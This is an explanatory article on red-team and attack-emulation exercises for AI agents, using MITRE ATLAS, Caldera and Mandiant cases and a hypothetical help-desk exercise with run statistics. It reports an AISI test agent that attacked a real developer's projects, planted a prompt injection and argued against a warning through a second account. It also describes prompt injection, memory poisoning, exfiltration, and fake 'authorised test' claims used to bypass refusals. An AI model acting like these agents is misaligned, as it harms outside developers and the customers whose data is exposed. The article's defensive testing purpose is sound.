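Agents can take a test further than its designers planned. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, with full internet access and its cybersecurity guardrails switched off. The agent noticed that a real developer's email address used a domain it had found in its test environment, and wrongly concluded that the developer's projects offered a way into its target. It submitted malicious code to one project and hid a prompt injection in another. When a student warned the developer, the agent disputed the warning and used a second account to support its case. The developer rejected the code, and AISI's preliminary investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

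AISI's agent was the attacker, but an agent under attack in an exercise can also send real emails or change real records. A written scope is therefore not enough, and software that the agents can't change should enforce the limits. The help desk's team could start with a copy of the system, invented customers and a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. It could later repeat the steps on the live system with the same invented customers, because the copy may have different settings or keep different logs.

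The team should also cap spending and have someone ready to stop the exercise. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an accounting agent that, with no attacker involved, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour.

Hostile text from an exercise also ends up in the logs. In one test, Mandiant put malicious code into a conversation with a customer's chatbot. The chatbot handled the code safely in its reply. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the software loaded the original code and gave them access to other cloud resources. In the post *New Mandiant special report*, Google employee Tanya (2026) therefore advises companies to harden the tools they use to view such logs. An exercise team can reduce the danger by using text that is harmless even if a program runs it or another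 model obeys it. At the end, the team has to delete its notes from the shared memory, or the agents may follow the test instructions in a real customer's case.

### MITRE's tools for emulation

Caldera is MITRE's free, open-source tool for automating attacks in security exercises. According to the magazine ADMIN, users combine individual attack steps into sequences, which small programs on the target machines carry out. These programs are called "agents" in Caldera, but they aren't AI agents. A team can run the same sequence again after each repair, and MITRE says defenders can watch the attack on a dashboard as it happens.

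In March 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced Arsenal, a Caldera plugin based on ATLAS. *Arsenal*'s steps from June 2023 include searching a machine for model files, finding its graphics processors and getting access to a model it runs. These tests are useful for a company that hosts its own models, but they don't show whether an email could mislead the help desk.

The Secure AI project has since produced material closer to what the help desk needs. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had written guidance, best practices and playbook structures for emulating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code consists of playbooks for Ansible, a common tool that automates the steps listed in a file. Users can choose which model to test, so a company could run the same scenario before and after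 changing models.

MITRE planned to publish a first version of the code through ATLAS's GitHub pages and connect it to Caldera through new plugins. Its progress is unclear. On 8 August, the only post on the project lead's page was still the May announcement by Cunningham and Dotter, but MITRE could have published code on GitHub without another post. A chatbot scenario would in any case cover only the beginning of an attack on the help desk, so the team would have to write its own steps for the shared memory and the tasks that agents give one another.

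### Mandiant's test of a coding assistant

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions, as Mandiant's testers showed with a company's internal AI assistant. According to Help Net Security, the assistant managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. The testers persuaded it that it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal repositories and upload them to the testers' account.

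A rule that checked only the destination's domain would have allowed the upload, since the company's own developers presumably used GitHub too. A rule would have to check who owned the receiving account to tell the theft from ordinary work. The help desk's rule for T0086 similarly checks the recipient. Help Net Security doesn't report whether the company's defenders noticed the upload, so the case shows the weakness more clearly than it shows how hard it is to detect.

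Real intruders also claim that their attacks are authorised tests. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes one who used this claim to get past refusals by two coding agents. A company should therefore never let an agent accept text as proof that a test is authorised, even during a real test. The organisers can keep the authorisation in a document for the human participants and leave it out of the agents' context. Otherwise the exercise would also test how the agents behave when their context indicates that nothing real is at stake.

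Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, describes a similar pattern in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*. In several engagements, his testers got in by deceiving people and then had the target company's authorised AI steal data or change policies. Mandiant sells these tests and doesn't say how many failed, so its examples don't show how common the problem is.

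### An exercise at the help desk

Suppose the help desk's team invents two customers, A and B, and gives B an account number that appears nowhere else. In the first part of the exercise, the team sends an email as A to try to get B's account number. In the second, it sends another email as A to plant a false note that affects a later case. The results in the table are also invented.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Expected record or alert | First result | Repair |
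|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A sends a billing complaint that also asks for B's account number | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | The email, labelled as outside text | Recorded | None |
| 2. The mail agent's summary misleads the planning agent into ordering a lookup of B | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001); no specific entry for one agent misleading another | The message, its sender and recipient, and the outside-text label | Message recorded, but label missing | Copy the label to every summary |
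| 3. The records agent looks up B | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) | The customer's name and the chain of requests back to A's email | Recorded, no alert | Restrict lookups to the customer whose case is open |
| 4. The mail agent sends B's account number to A | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | An alert, with the message held | Missed | Repair step 2, then run again |
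| 5. A's second email gets the mail agent to save a false rule that copies of refund letters go to a test address | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | The memory write, with the email as its source | Write recorded, but source missing | Save the source and case number with each note |
| 6. The next day, the planning agent reads the note while handling a refund for B, and the mail agent sends a copy of the letter to the test address | T0080.000, then T0086 | A memory read linked to step 5, and an alert with the letter held | Missed | Give any task based on the note the same outside-text label |

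The alert failed at step 4 because the label was missing at step 2. The mail agent wrote its reply in a new run that no longer contained A's email, so the rule couldn't detect that an outsider had influenced the message. If the team had tested only the last step, it might have rewritten a rule that was working as designed. Charting the results by ATLAS number also has a weakness, because the missed alert would appear under T0086 even though the fault was in the message between the two agents.

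Restricting lookups at step 3 should stop the theft before step 4. To test the alert, the team would then have to put B's account number into a draft reply by hand. The alert is still worth testing because the restriction might fail.

For step 6, the team needs to close the first case, restart the agents and open a new case that doesn't mention the email. Otherwise the hostile text could still be in an agent's context, and the team might wrongly attribute the result to the memory store. The team should also run the refund once without the false note, to check whether the agents send copies to the test address anyway.

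Mandiant's testers produced a delayed effect like this in a real application. They used a permissions flaw to save a malicious prompt in another user's profile. Every time that user logged in, the application's agent emailed private data to the testers.

### How many runs are enough

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same email can fool an agent in one run and fail in the next. One failed attack therefore proves very little. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack's success rate depends on the session and may not be reproducible, and suggests estimating it from a series of runs.

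Suppose the team makes its repairs and runs the first attack 20 times, and A never gets B's account number. If the attack's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that would still produce 20 failures at least 5 per cent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If an attack fails in all twenty test runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is still about one in seven. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep sending emails.

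| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing a detection rule can take even more runs, because only successful attacks count towards its recall. If the attack worked in six of 20 runs and the rule caught all six, the 95 per cent lower bound on recall would be 0.05^(1/6), or about 61 per cent.

These bounds apply only to the system as it was during the test. A new model may respond differently to the same email, and so may the old model after a developer changes its instructions or adds a tool. So the team can't simply add 20 runs on the new model to 20 on the old one and claim the bound for 40. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly, especially after a change to the application's structure.

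The result is even less reliable when attackers adapt. Running one email 20 times shows how often that email works, but an attacker can keep rewriting it, as Lee and Tiwari did to get past a marker on agents' messages. The team would learn more from 20 differently worded emails, though it would still be testing only the kinds of email it had thought of.

### Known attacks and open-ended testing

Critics of these exercises object that a catalogue contains only attacks already recorded. The objection is strong for agents. A help-desk team that took its steps only from the July 2026 file could easily leave out step 2, because ATLAS had no specific entry for it. The team could detect every technique on its list and still miss a new kind of attack.

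Known attacks are still worth testing because many still work. Kutscher says that companies worry about new threats such as model poisoning but forget basic security controls, and that his testers found unencrypted traffic between an AI system and a browser at a financial company. Repeating a fixed set of steps also lets a team check that an earlier fix still works after an update, which it can't do if testers choose a new route each time.

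Open-ended red teaming can cover some of what the catalogue leaves out. At the help desk, the organisers could give testers an email address and the goal of obtaining B's account number, and let them choose their own method. If the testers succeeded, the team could add their method to the regular exercise and propose an ATLAS entry to MITRE if there wasn't one already.

Software can help with the search. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated tests found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of tests. They also cite Microsoft's tests of 100 AI products, which suggest that automation widens coverage but people are still essential. AISI's test shows that a free search can be both useful and dangerous, since the agent found a route that nobody had planned, and that route led to a stranger's software.

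Open-ended testing has limits too, because a second team might succeed where the first found nothing in a week. For most companies it makes sense to run the catalogue exercise often and the open-ended test, which takes more skilled work and is harder to repeat, less often.

An ATLAS label can make test results seem to cover more than they do. Promptfoo, a testing tool, groups its tests by ATLAS tactic. Its tests for Resource Development check whether a system refuses to help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic covers an attacker's own preparations, such as publishing a poisoned tool, so a system could pass the tests and still leave its users exposed to poisoned tools. Immersive's *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* (2026) announces a chart, laid out like the ATLAS matrix, that shows which training labs a company's staff have completed.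 The chart is useful for planning training, but a manager could mistake it for a chart of the attacks the company can detect.

### Measuring the improvement

Exercises like these should improve detection, because the team repairs specific faults and then checks the repairs. It is hard to say how much, because neither Cunningham and Dotter's announcement nor Mandiant's March report compares detection before and after an exercise. Wilson (2025) concludes in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* that automated tests during development can evaluate how well one of ATLAS's recommended countermeasures works against prompt injection. Such tests are useful for checking prevention, but a company also needs to know whether it would notice the attacks that get through.

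The help desk's team could measure its progress by running the same attacks and the same ordinary cases before and after the repairs. It should also hold back some differently worded attacks until the repairs are finished, then use them to check whether the new rule catches only the attack wording the team used while writing it.

Small numbers can mislead here as well. Suppose the attack works in every run, and the team misses three of 20 before the repair and none of 20 afterwards. If the repair had made no difference, all three misses would still fall in the first 20 runs with probability

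(20 × 19 × 18) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.12.

A repair that did nothing would therefore produce a result this good about one time in eight. The team has better reason to trust the repair if the logs show that the outside-text label, which was missing in the first three failures, now reaches the rule every time.
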